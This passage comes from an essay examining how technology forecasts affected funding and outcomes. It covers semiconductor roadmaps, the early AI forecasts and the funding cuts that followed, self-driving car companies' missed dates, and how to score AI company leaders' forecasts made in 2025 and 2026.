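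The 2017 successor roadmap gave that year's cell area as 2,650. The 2003 forecast for 2017 was only about 6% too small, while the 2011 forecast was about half the 2017 figure. Between those editions, researchers found a new structure that solved a problem with no known solution in 2001. The forecasts then became too optimistic. In the study by Hilary and colleagues, executives' earnings forecasts similarly became too optimistic after a run of successes. The roadmap data are a single series, but they suggest that more recent information doesn't always make a forecast more accurate.

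### Heat, cost and the limits of belief

Processor speed was the most visible disappointment. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out the effects of shrinking every dimension of a transistor and lowering its voltage in proportion. If each dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its previous length, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each switches about 1.4 times as fast, and the chip uses no more power per unit of area. The roadmaps' tables included chip frequency, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, which should have risen with every generation under Dennard's rules.

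The rules stopped working when engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Smaller transistors leak more current even when switched off, and the leakage turns into heat. Flamm writes that processors hit a "brick wall" of power and heat in 2003 and 2004. Manufacturers introduced five more generations by 2015. If each had multiplied clock speed by 1.4, the successors to a 3-gigahertz processor from 2004 would have run at about 17 gigahertz. But Kyu, writing after 2017, says typical speeds are often above 3 gigahertz.

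Chipmakers still believed in Moore's law, and a much faster processor would have made a company a great deal of money, but they could not overcome the heat. They instead used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which speeds up a program only if programmers can divide its work among the processors. The number of transistors kept growing, as Moore's law originally predicted, but the steady rise in speed that many people associated with the law ended.

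Rising costs led many companies to stop building advanced factories and pay specialists such as Taiwan's TSMC to make their chips. Kyu reports that the price of a chip factory doubled every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015, while worldwide chip sales grew by 4.8% a year between 1996 and 2016. At those rates, the cost of a factory rises 32-fold over 20 years and sales rise about 2.6-fold. Kyu suggests that the determination to keep up with Moore's law may have driven up costs, though he doesn't estimate by how much.

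The pace slowed while the forecast was still in use. By Kyu's dates, processors took about three years to go from 22 nm to 14 nm. The 2001 roadmap put the redbrick wall for memory cells 12 years away, about as long as the industry usually needed to find a solution and prepare it for mass production. The 2017 roadmap put it four years away.

Wong and Plummer (2023) explain in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* that the name of a chip generation, such as "7 nm", no longer gives the size of any particular part and is used mainly for marketing. Different companies' labels can't be compared directly. IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), which succeeded the earlier roadmaps, contains a chart titled "Moore's Law continues unabated" and another titled "Industry unrealistic node nomenclature". A company could introduce new generation names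 on schedule while its transistors improved more slowly.

Economists have also found it hard to say when the benefits faded. *Measuring Moore's Law*, a later chapter by Flamm, reports that the cost of making a transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year "while it lasted". In the official American price index, chip prices had almost stopped falling by the mid-2010s. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue that the index had become misleading because Intel now kept a chip's list price steady for longer, and that processor performance was still improving rapidly.

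### Conditions that made the forecast useful

Engineers could make precise long-range plans for chips because they knew how to improve them. They used Dennard's rules to work out what a transistor 12 years away would need, so they could identify the missing material or machine. When the rules failed for processor speed, the roadmaps no longer had a basis for forecasting it.

The forecast was useful as a common date only because many firms depended on one another. A company that made its own machines, materials and chips could have used an internal schedule. The firms also needed legal permission to plan together, since regulators might normally object to rivals agreeing on when to introduce new technology. A 1980s American law gave registered research consortia limited protection from antitrust cases.

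Anyone could check whether the semiconductor industry had met a milestone. The international roadmap dated the start of production to when one company began, provided a second followed within three months. The compute used to train AI systems can be measured in a similar way, but AI companies have no agreed test for whether AGI has arrived by a forecast year.

Frequent revisions to the roadmaps limited the harm from forecasting errors. A supplier that relied on the 2011 forecast for memory cells could correct its plans two years later, when the new edition forecast slower progress. Revisions helped the makers of equipment for 300-millimetre wafers less, because they had already spent the money when the forecast date changed.

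## Early AI forecasts and the funding that followed, 1957 to 1993

The first AI researchers had no measured trend like the one Moore used for his forecast, so they predicted how fast the field would advance based on a handful of working programs.

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet address to operations researchers in Pittsburgh, later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon and his co-author, Allen Newell, made four forecasts for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; critics would find considerable aesthetic value in music written by a computer; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Three years before the address, Simon had argued that a public forecast can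 come true even if it affects the outcome.

Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the forecasts with the evidence Simon gave for them. One program could find proofs of theorems, another played checkers fairly well, and several could play chess at a basic level. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few such programs.

The chess forecast came true after 40 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The mathematician Richard Bellman had objected to the forecasts at once. In their reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958), Simon and Newell summarised his view that the forecasts were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". In an email exchange 40 years later, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology"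 and wrote that he would make them again.

### How typical the forecasts were

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known forecasts.

His main example is Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep many jobs, because they would do whatever machines were relatively worst at, such as manual work on rough ground or face-to-face services. This context qualifies his forecast about employment more than his forecast about what machines would be able to do. Simon also wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of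 an organisation in much less than 25 years.

Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he may not have said it. Minsky denied the quotation, and the article had serious errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

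Most early papers on AI made no dated forecasts. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The survey shows that Simon's and Minsky's forecasts didn't represent opinion in the field by the time the best-known funding cuts began. It doesn't show what most researchers believed in 1957, before they had 15 years of difficulties to learn from.

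### Who paid for the first laboratories

American AI research depended on military money, mostly from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that because the field had few products to sell, it had to persuade a handful of rich sponsors that spectacular success was close.

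The pattern of grants only partly supports this argument. Most of ARPA's AI money went to MIT and Stanford. Carnegie Tech, where Simon and Newell worked, at first received much less, despite their forecasts. Personal connections probably mattered more than forecasts. J.C.R. Licklider, who gave MIT generous grants as director of ARPA's computing office, had taught there.

Licklider was also more cautious than Simon. In 1960 he cited an Air Force study's prediction that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He wanted people and computers to work together in the meantime, which he thought might last 10 years or 500. So he could have had good reason to fund AI research without believing the boldest forecasts. But according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, Stanford's laboratory began in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within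 a decade, so optimism may have helped there.

Military agencies paid for about 80% of all federal research and development in the 1950s, and AI received a small part of it. Haigh describes the founders of AI as diverting "a few buckets of money" from a flood of Cold War spending. If he is right, the forecasts may have affected which researchers got the money more than how much the government spent on computing.

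### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

A timeline forecast for machine translation preceded Simon's address. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The linguist Léon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side of the project, predicted that machines might well translate important subjects in several languages in "five, perhaps three, years".

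Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how little the program could do with its 250 dictionary entries and six rules. The Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal", and one rule chose between them by looking at the ending. The researchers wrote some dictionary entries specially for the 20 or so sentences on general topics, which impressed journalists most. Adding more words would not have turned the program into a general translator.

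Dostert wanted the demonstration to attract money, but Georgetown waited almost two and a half years for its first grant. Soviet researchers had read about the demonstration and built a similar system, which they were ready to show by early 1956. In June of that year the US National Science Foundation gave Georgetown $100,000, apparently in response to Soviet interest. The Central Intelligence Agency supplied $65,000 of it. The forecast and demonstration thus seem to have brought in money partly by prompting a Soviet response that alarmed Washington.

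Georgetown used the grant to hire more than twenty researchers. They examined the 1954 program for a few months and then abandoned its approach, so the demonstration had sped up the funding without giving them a design to build on.

The National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research* lists $19.8 million in federal spending up to 1965. Hutchins (1996) estimates in *ALPAC* that only $12 million to $13 million went to machine translation research in the United States, because much of the military money paid for computer equipment. Georgetown received about $1.7 million. Other research groups had dismissed Dostert's demonstration as premature publicity, but MIT received its first grant, for $18,700, in October 1954, well before Georgetown received its own.

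By 1964, Georgetown had installed working machine translation systems at an American nuclear laboratory and a European one in Italy. That April, the government agencies funding the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review the field. Its report, *Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966), concluded that there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation.

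The 1954 demonstration had helped to attract money in the 1950s, but ten years later the committee also used it as evidence against the field, judging its sentences more readable than translations by the newer systems. The comparison was unfair, because the newer programs had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them.

Besides criticising the quality of machine translations, the committee found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Machine translation at an Air Force centre took 109 days, mostly because of editing and production, while outside contractors took at least 65. The committee estimated that readers needed twice as long for unedited machine translations as for human ones, so human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. It wrote that it might have taken a different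 view if there had been a pressing need, which a much more modest forecast in 1954 would not have created.

Funding had started to change before the report appeared. Air Force spending rose to $1.5 million in 1959, the last year of Dostert's forecast, fell to $561,000 in 1962, and then jumped to just over $2 million in 1964. The fall looks like the reaction of disappointed sponsors, though the later increase weakens that explanation. Georgetown received nothing after 1963, and projects at three other universities had ended by 1964, but projects lasted until 1972 at Wayne State University and 1975 at the University of Texas.

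Even so, Hutchins blames ALPAC for about ten years of neglect of machine translation in the United States, and for longer neglect by government funders. He recalls that researchers found an interest in the field almost shameful. The funding had produced some useful knowledge, and ALPAC thought the most important result of the research was its effect on linguistics. But it recommended spending on aids for human translators rather than on machine translation.

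### British research and the Lighthill report

Britain's most important AI laboratory was Donald Michie's at the University of Edinburgh. Michie favoured large projects with industrial uses, and hoped to combine work on automation with work on the brain in a new science of machine intelligence. In 1971, the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field.

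Lighthill spent 39 working days on his survey, which the Council published in 1973 as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues), with replies from Michie and others. He divided AI into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and work meant to connect the two. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he found real gains in factory automation and psychology but dismissed most "pure" AI research. One of his technical objections was that the number of possibilities a program must search can grow so fast that it cancels out the benefit of a faster computer.

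He praised Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a recent program that answered questions about blocks on a simulated table, but thought that one such success proved little. Winograd later acknowledged that he had carefully scripted SHRDLU's famous dialogue and that the program had never worked reliably, even with blocks.

According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government used Lighthill's report to end support for AI at all but two universities. Lighthill could point to broken promises, but the Council had other reasons to act. Agar (2020) found in *What is science for* that the Council steered the supposedly independent report from the start. Haigh goes further, writing that the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Edinburgh's AI researchers had also quarrelled among themselves, and other departments resented their publicity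 and light teaching duties. Lighthill himself had long believed that the best research stays close to practical problems.

The report also came out when British and American researchers were giving much later dates than Simon had. If broken promises caused the cuts, the people who lost their funding often lost it because of forecasts that others had made years before.

Some of the losses were temporary. In 1982 two advisers recommended a significant increase in Edinburgh's staff and facilities. One of them, Roger Needham, had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973. Lighthill maintained that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh by sidelining Michie. By 1982, British ministers also had a new reason to fund AI.

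### Japan's plan and the American response

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could instruct in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and former student of Simon's, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the federal government spent heavily on AI.

Feigenbaum specialised in expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers have collected from human experts, so he had a professional interest in the spending he recommended. His campaign succeeded before anyone knew whether Japan's plan would work.

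In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh describes the programmes that followed. Britain's Alvey project restored the funding that the country had cut after the Lighthill report, and European governments set up ESPRIT. In the United States, Haigh writes, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an industry consortium with government backing, gave Doug Lenat 400 researchers and more than $500 million to encode everyday knowledge. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983.

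Japan's forecast clearly affected funding through the reaction of rivals. Much of the extra money went to those rivals, so the forecast may have done more for AI in the United States and Europe than for the Japanese project itself. But American firms also had their own reasons to buy expert systems. The computer maker DEC used a program called XCON to turn customers' orders into complete specifications, and claimed that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

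DARPA promised Congress that its research would have direct military uses, including a vehicle that could drive itself. The programme assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would work on a large scale once computers were powerful enough. A demonstration vehicle was a sensible way to test whether the parts worked together, but if any one of them didn't work, Congress would easily see the failure.

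At a 1984 conference, the researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case in which autonomous vehicles failed, Japan gave up on its computing program, companies lost interest and nobody could get money for AI. He said some people called this an "AI winter". The field was still booming at the time. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

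Much of McDermott's scenario then came true. DARPA abandoned the land vehicle at the end of 1987, although vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon (the former Carnegie Tech) later proved useful. Speech recognition progressed well, but the agency moved computing money towards fast numerical calculation. The market for expert systems collapsed, and Lenat's project never achieved its original aim, though a private company continued it.

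Muehlhauser found little sign that forecasts of human-level AI drove this boom. A collection of published forecasts contained only three from 1971 to 1992, all based on computing power rather than expert systems. Investors can evidently lose confidence in a technology when narrower commercial promises fail, even if nobody has promised them human-level AI.

### Why the money stopped

Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that researchers had become trapped into making increasingly exaggerated claims when money was hard to get. If so, a shortage of funds produced some of the optimistic forecasts. Someone who saw bold promises just before a funding cut might blame the promises for the cut, when the same shortage had caused both.

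The cuts of the 1970s also had a political cause. During the Vietnam War, Congress worried about military influence on universities, and in 1973 it banned ARPA from funding work without a direct military use. The ban would have applied even if AI researchers had been more cautious. But working products could have made it easier to show a military use, so the field's failure to deliver them probably made the ban more damaging.

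AI as a whole may not have shrunk in that decade. By Haigh's count, SIGART, the AI group within the main American association for computing, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew by about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and 23% a year after it. These figures measure interest rather than money, so a few leading laboratories could have lost large grants while hundreds of people elsewhere joined the field.

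Cheaper computers are another common explanation for the collapse in the late 1980s. Two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations with special processors for Lisp, then the main AI programming language. As ordinary computers improved, customers had less reason to buy a special machine. Those companies could have failed even if every forecast about expert systems had come true.

Customers also stopped buying the software, which cheap computers do not explain, since it could have run on ordinary machines. Haigh attributes this to maintenance. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. At $200,000 each per year, they would have cost about $12 million a year, well below the savings that DEC claimed. A company with a tenth of those savings would lose money if it needed more than 20 maintainers at that cost.

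Like AI, relational databases, which store information in linked tables, began as a bold idea whose practicality people disputed. Start-ups with university connections sold them too, but they became a lasting industry. Optimistic forecasts about computer graphics and networks also eventually came true. Sponsors seem to forgive a forecast date that was too early if they eventually get something useful.

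The evidence suggests that broken promises played a modest role in the machine translation and British cuts, by giving funders who already had doubts a public reason to stop. They probably mattered more in the cuts to Strategic Computing, which DARPA had justified to Congress by promising specific military results, though general budget cuts also contributed.

### What the forecasts may have bought

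Early money was worth less to AI than the same money would have been later, because improving chips kept making computing cheaper. But researchers take time to train, and the early laboratories trained a generation of them. Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published from 1971 to 1977, and every author had a degree from MIT or Stanford.

The forecasts may also have strengthened the wrong approach. Simon, Newell and Minsky all favoured programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. After Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of simple neural networks in 1969, funding for such networks fell to almost nothing, and one standard textbook of 1983 dismissed them in two sentences. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. Even with more funding, they might have made little progress on the computers of the 1970s, so modern systems would not necessarily have arrived much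 earlier.

If Simon and Minsky had promised less between 1957 and 1970, military sponsors might still have paid for much the same laboratories because they wanted better computers. Or the two men's students might have gone into other fields, and the work might have started ten years later but avoided the cuts. Funding records can't show which would have happened, because the same few sponsors heard the forecasts, knew the researchers personally and had military reasons to spend.

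Comparisons between countries could help show how the early promises affected AI. In South Korea, for example, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while the field declined in the United States and Britain. But South Korean researchers could read American and British results without having paid for them, so the comparison can't show how AI would have developed if nobody had made those promises.

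## Self-driving car forecasts, 2015 to 2026

Developers of self-driving cars are easier to compare than the first AI laboratories, because several companies attempted similar projects at the same time and announced dates for them. Waymo began in 2009 as a project at Google and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. General Motors (GM) bought Cruise, a rival of Waymo, in 2016. Uber, Ford and Tesla also had self-driving programmes.

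Most of the industry expected self-driving cars far too soon. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes roboticist Rodney Brooks's list of forecasts by car company executives since 2017. The executives all expected self-driving cars to be generally available within a few years, but none of their forecasts had come true by 2024.

### What the companies forecast and delivered

A ride is driverless if nobody in the vehicle is supervising it, even if staff can help remotely. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the American robotaxi services (taxi services that use self-driving cars) all had remote operators who could intervene.

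The table lists public forecasts by the companies or their chief executives.

| Company and date | Forecast | Result by the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2015 | A car capable of full autonomy in about three years | No such car |
| Ford, August 2016 | A car without a steering wheel or pedals in a ride service in 2021 | No driverless service |
| Cruise (GM), November 2017 | A large commercial robotaxi service in 2019 | No public service; Cruise postponed it in July 2019 |
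| Uber, January 2018 | Self-driving cars in regular service within 18 months | Supervised tests only |
| Waymo, early 2018 | A self-driving ride service open to the public in 2018 | Opened in December 2018, with safety drivers |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | Public driverless rides only around Phoenix in early 2022 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None |
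| Tesla, July 2025 | A robotaxi service for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Supervised rides in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area |

Waymo, the eventual leader, was also too optimistic. It had forecast a million trips a day, but in October 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 71,000 a day. The forecast implied 50 trips a day per car. Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report, gives about 3,000 cars and 500,000 weekly rides for early 2026, or about 24 rides a day per car.

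| Company | First driverless rides open to the public | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | October 2020 | Driverless service in 15 US cities |
| Cruise | February 2022 | Closed; GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Tesla | January 2026 | Driverless service in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida; safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Uber | None with its own system | Sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 |
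| Ford | None | Closed Argo AI, its self-driving venture with Volkswagen, in 2022 |

By early September 2026 Tesla's robotaxis had driven a million miles without supervision, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). But Tesla had driven about 620,000 of its million miles in roughly six weeks. Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) reports that Tesla had about 50 vehicles in that city in June, while Waymo had more than 250. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that by mid-November Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on Texas's register of driverless vehicles and Waymo had 1,321. A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers, so the register indicates Tesla's plans better than the size of its service.

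Tesla's results still lag behind its forecasts. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected fully autonomous Teslas in a quarter to a half of the United States by the end of the year, including dozens of major cities. Waymo may also miss its latest target. In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, it said new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026. By the end of October it operated in 15 cities.

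### Launching on time with a human on board

Companies sometimes met a forecast date by releasing less than they had forecast. In January 2025, Musk announced that Tesla would launch unsupervised driving in Austin by June (Fortune, 2025). The service opened on 22 June with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Tesla began removing these employees from the cars seven months later. Waymo had similarly met its date in 2018 by releasing less than it had forecast, and it took another 22 months to open a driverless service to the public.

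Brooks (2026) does not count a service with a safety driver as driverless when he scores forecasts. By that rule, both companies missed their dates. A supervised launch could still speed up later work, because the company learns how to handle passengers and finds faults on real trips. It could also take engineers away from the harder task of removing the driver. The launch dates alone don't show which effect was larger.

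### Money before and after the missed dates

Forecasts and large investments often came close together. In April 2019 Musk forecast a million robotaxis for the following year. Less than two weeks later Tesla began raising about $2.7 billion from investors, and Musk told them that self-driving would make it a $500 billion company. The timing suggests that the forecast helped sell the shares, though Tesla had just lost about $700 million in a quarter and would probably have needed to raise money anyway.

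Optimism also affected spending inside companies. Court documents show that in 2016 Uber planned for 75,000 self-driving vehicles by 2019 and was spending about $20 million a month on the technology. The plan was private, so its optimism evidently wasn't just meant for investors.

Investors often kept funding companies that had missed their launch dates. Cruise raised more than $2 billion at a $30 billion valuation in January 2021, 18 months after it abandoned its planned 2019 launch. Uber's self-driving unit raised $1 billion from Toyota, Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund in April 2019, a year after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian.

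Uber, Ford and GM later withdrew. In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, and invested $400 million in Aurora. Ford had committed $1 billion to Argo AI in 2017, six months after its forecast for 2021, and wrote off $2.7 billion when it closed the company. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it withdrew, citing the time and money still needed and growing competition. Missed dates may have made the owners less patient, but the reasons GM gave would also make sense if Cruise had never announced a date.

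Tesla has kept investors' confidence through more than ten years of missed forecasts. Its shares closed at a record $481 in December 2025, which Fortune (2026) credits partly to Musk's vision. In October 2026 the company was worth about $1.4 trillion. The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026) links that value to hopes for self-driving software, robotaxis, energy storage and humanoid robots, so only part of it depends on self-driving cars.

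In the third quarter of 2026, Tesla's capital spending was $4.73 billion, about $2.8 billion less than analysts had expected, and it still had $1.53 billion of cash left over. A shortage of money probably did not limit its robotaxis that year. Tesla also collects money from customers for its supervised driving software, which still requires the driver's constant attention. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports 1.74 million active subscriptions to the software, at $99 a month in the United States. If every subscriber paid that price, Tesla would receive about $170 million a month.

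Waymo has depended on a rich parent company. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million, while Alphabet as a whole made an operating profit of $40.6 billion. Waymo also raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. By then it had millions of completed rides to show investors, so this money is weak evidence that forecasts had an effect.

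### What investigators found after two collisions

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, concluded in 2019 that the car's operator had failed to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to guard against their growing inattention. It traced these three failings to the company's inadequate safety culture. The board didn't mention schedule pressure in its statement of probable cause.

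On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department ruled that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

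The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, later imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging. Official investigators made findings about the car's behaviour and Cruise's disclosures, but did not attribute the collision to schedule pressure. The investigations of the two collisions did not establish that optimistic dates cause careless work.

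### How governments responded

Competition between states helped Uber start testing in Arizona. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had no testing permit, and Arizona's governor welcomed the cars. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death. The Safety Board later listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the crash.

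Regulators have also intervened as driverless services have grown. Federal agencies investigated how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an audit of whether Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, met federal safety standards. Both companies were carrying passengers by then, so regulators could respond to actual vehicles rather than forecasts.

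Forecasts have had few legal consequences. Tesla investors sued in 2023, claiming that Musk had misled them about when self-driving would arrive. A judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that his statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. European regulators have paid more attention to the name of Tesla's software. The company agreed to call its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, according to The Standard.

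If regulators limit the number of robotaxis, a more optimistic forecast won't produce more driverless rides. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, told investors in October 2026 that he expected regulation to become the main constraint in the first half of 2027. He also saw "a clear path" to millions of vehicles "in the coming months" wherever governments allowed them, MundoNow reports in Spanish.

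### The case for aggressive dates

In October 2024 Musk told investors, "I tend to be a little optimistic with time frames." He defended aggressive deadlines at the TED conference in 2022, saying that work expands to fill the time available, so a project rarely finishes before its deadline. If he is right, a manager who sets a cautious deadline will probably not get an early result.

This is an argument for setting internal targets, not for giving the date to customers and shareholders. Supporters could reply that a public promise is harder to abandon, and that ambitious dates attract engineers who want to work on something important. In the software studies, the evidence for tight deadlines was mixed.

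Musk's best-known production target shows why the effect of optimistic targets is difficult to test. According to Fortune, in 2017 he pushed Tesla's workers into what he called "production hell" to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December. They reached that rate in the summer of 2018, about six months late. With a gentler target, they might have taken until 2019, or avoided mistakes and finished sooner.

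Ambitious goals that competitors find absurd are sometimes nearly met. Stratechery's *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons* recalls that an executive at Arianespace, a European rocket company, called the low launch prices promised by Elon Musk's SpaceX "a dream". In 2020 Musk said a launch could cost $15 million in the best case. SpaceX's success shows that an outsider's disbelief is poor evidence against a goal, but not that announcing the goal helped. The goal was also a price rather than a date.

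Optimistic forecasts can also lead employees to quit. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2017 that Tesla's promise of full self-driving had caused dissent among its engineers, and that the team had lost at least ten engineers and four senior managers within months. Some may have left for higher pay, since many companies were hiring self-driving experts.

A public promise can also make a design harder to change. In October 2016 Tesla said that all its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. Waymo uses lidar, which measures distances with lasers, while Tesla relies on cameras. If Tesla had later decided that it needed lidar, it would have had to admit that the cars it had already sold lacked a necessary part. Musk may still have stayed with cameras purely for technical and cost reasons.

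### How much the comparison can show

Tesla made the boldest forecasts of the five companies, but Waymo opened driverless rides to the public more than five years before Tesla did. This is weaker evidence than it may seem against the idea that bold forecasts decide which company is first. If boldness made no difference and all five companies had equal chances, the boldest would have had an 80% chance of not being first.

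The companies also didn't have equal chances of success. Waymo had started in 2009, and Alphabet could pay for years of losses. Tesla's task may have been harder, because it was developing a system for ordinary customers' cars on almost any road, while Waymo was preparing a taxi service for limited areas. A company that is behind may also make bolder promises to keep investors interested, in which case slow progress would be causing the forecasts.

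Tesla could still overtake Waymo. Its Cybercab fleet in Austin grew from fewer than 40 vehicles to more than 300 in about a month, according to The Standard. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) forecasts that the success of self-driving cars in the United States will depend only on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. Tesla's expansion already makes that forecast look doubtful. But if Tesla did take the lead, the reason might be its cheaper cars or its experience with mass production.

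The record makes a very strong effect unlikely. Musk forecast in October 2015 that Tesla would need about three years, and its first driverless public rides came after about ten and a quarter. If the actual time was a weighted average of his forecast and the time Tesla would have needed without it, then giving the forecast a weight of one third, as in the example of the 18-month project, means Tesla would otherwise have needed almost 14 years and started these rides in 2029. With a weight of two thirds, it would have needed almost 25 years and started in 2040.

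It is hard to believe that Tesla would have started as late as 2040 without Musk's forecast, since Waymo was carrying passengers without drivers in 2020 and Tesla could have learned from its success. Tesla could have started in 2029, or in 2026, in which case the forecast saved no time. Musk also repeated his forecast almost every year, so no single date could account for any effect his optimism had.

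## Anthropic's and OpenAI's dated forecasts, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given dates by which they expected AI to do certain kinds of work. Most self-driving car companies missed their own forecast dates by years. Anthropic and OpenAI came closer, but how close depends on how one scores a forecast that comes true late.

### Scoring late forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. Most other people underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public did so the most, while AI experts came closer.

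AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives company leaders a much worse record, because it counts any forecast that misses its date as wrong. By August 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed, three of them from company leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would write 90% of code. Musk forecast AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year. An agent is an AI system that carries out many-step tasks with little supervision.

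The table shows how the two methods treat a six-month forecast. It also includes Musk's 2015 forecast that Tesla would have a fully autonomous car in about three years. Pace is the forecast time divided by the actual time.

| Forecast time | Actual time | Hit or miss | Delay | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | Hit | None | 100% |
| 6 months | 8 months | Miss | 2 months | 75% |
| 6 months | 18 months | Miss | 12 months | 33% |
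| 36 months (Tesla) | 123 months, to its first driverless public rides | Miss | 87 months | 29% |

If forecasts are scored only as hits or misses, a two-month delay counts the same as a seven-year delay. Scoring by length of delay separates them, but Todd's description of the leaders as only a little too optimistic understates the error in the slowest cases. When something forecast to take six months takes 18, the forecast is wrong by almost the same factor as Musk's forecast for Tesla. The six-month forecast does less damage because people wait one extra year instead of seven.

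The difference between a fixed delay and a proportional one matters more for longer forecasts. In March 2025 Anthropic said it expected what it calls powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, about two years away. If powerful AI arrives a year late, it would come around early 2028, but if it takes three times as long as forecast, it would come in 2031. Todd's rule is about six-month promises, so we can't use it to tell which is more likely.

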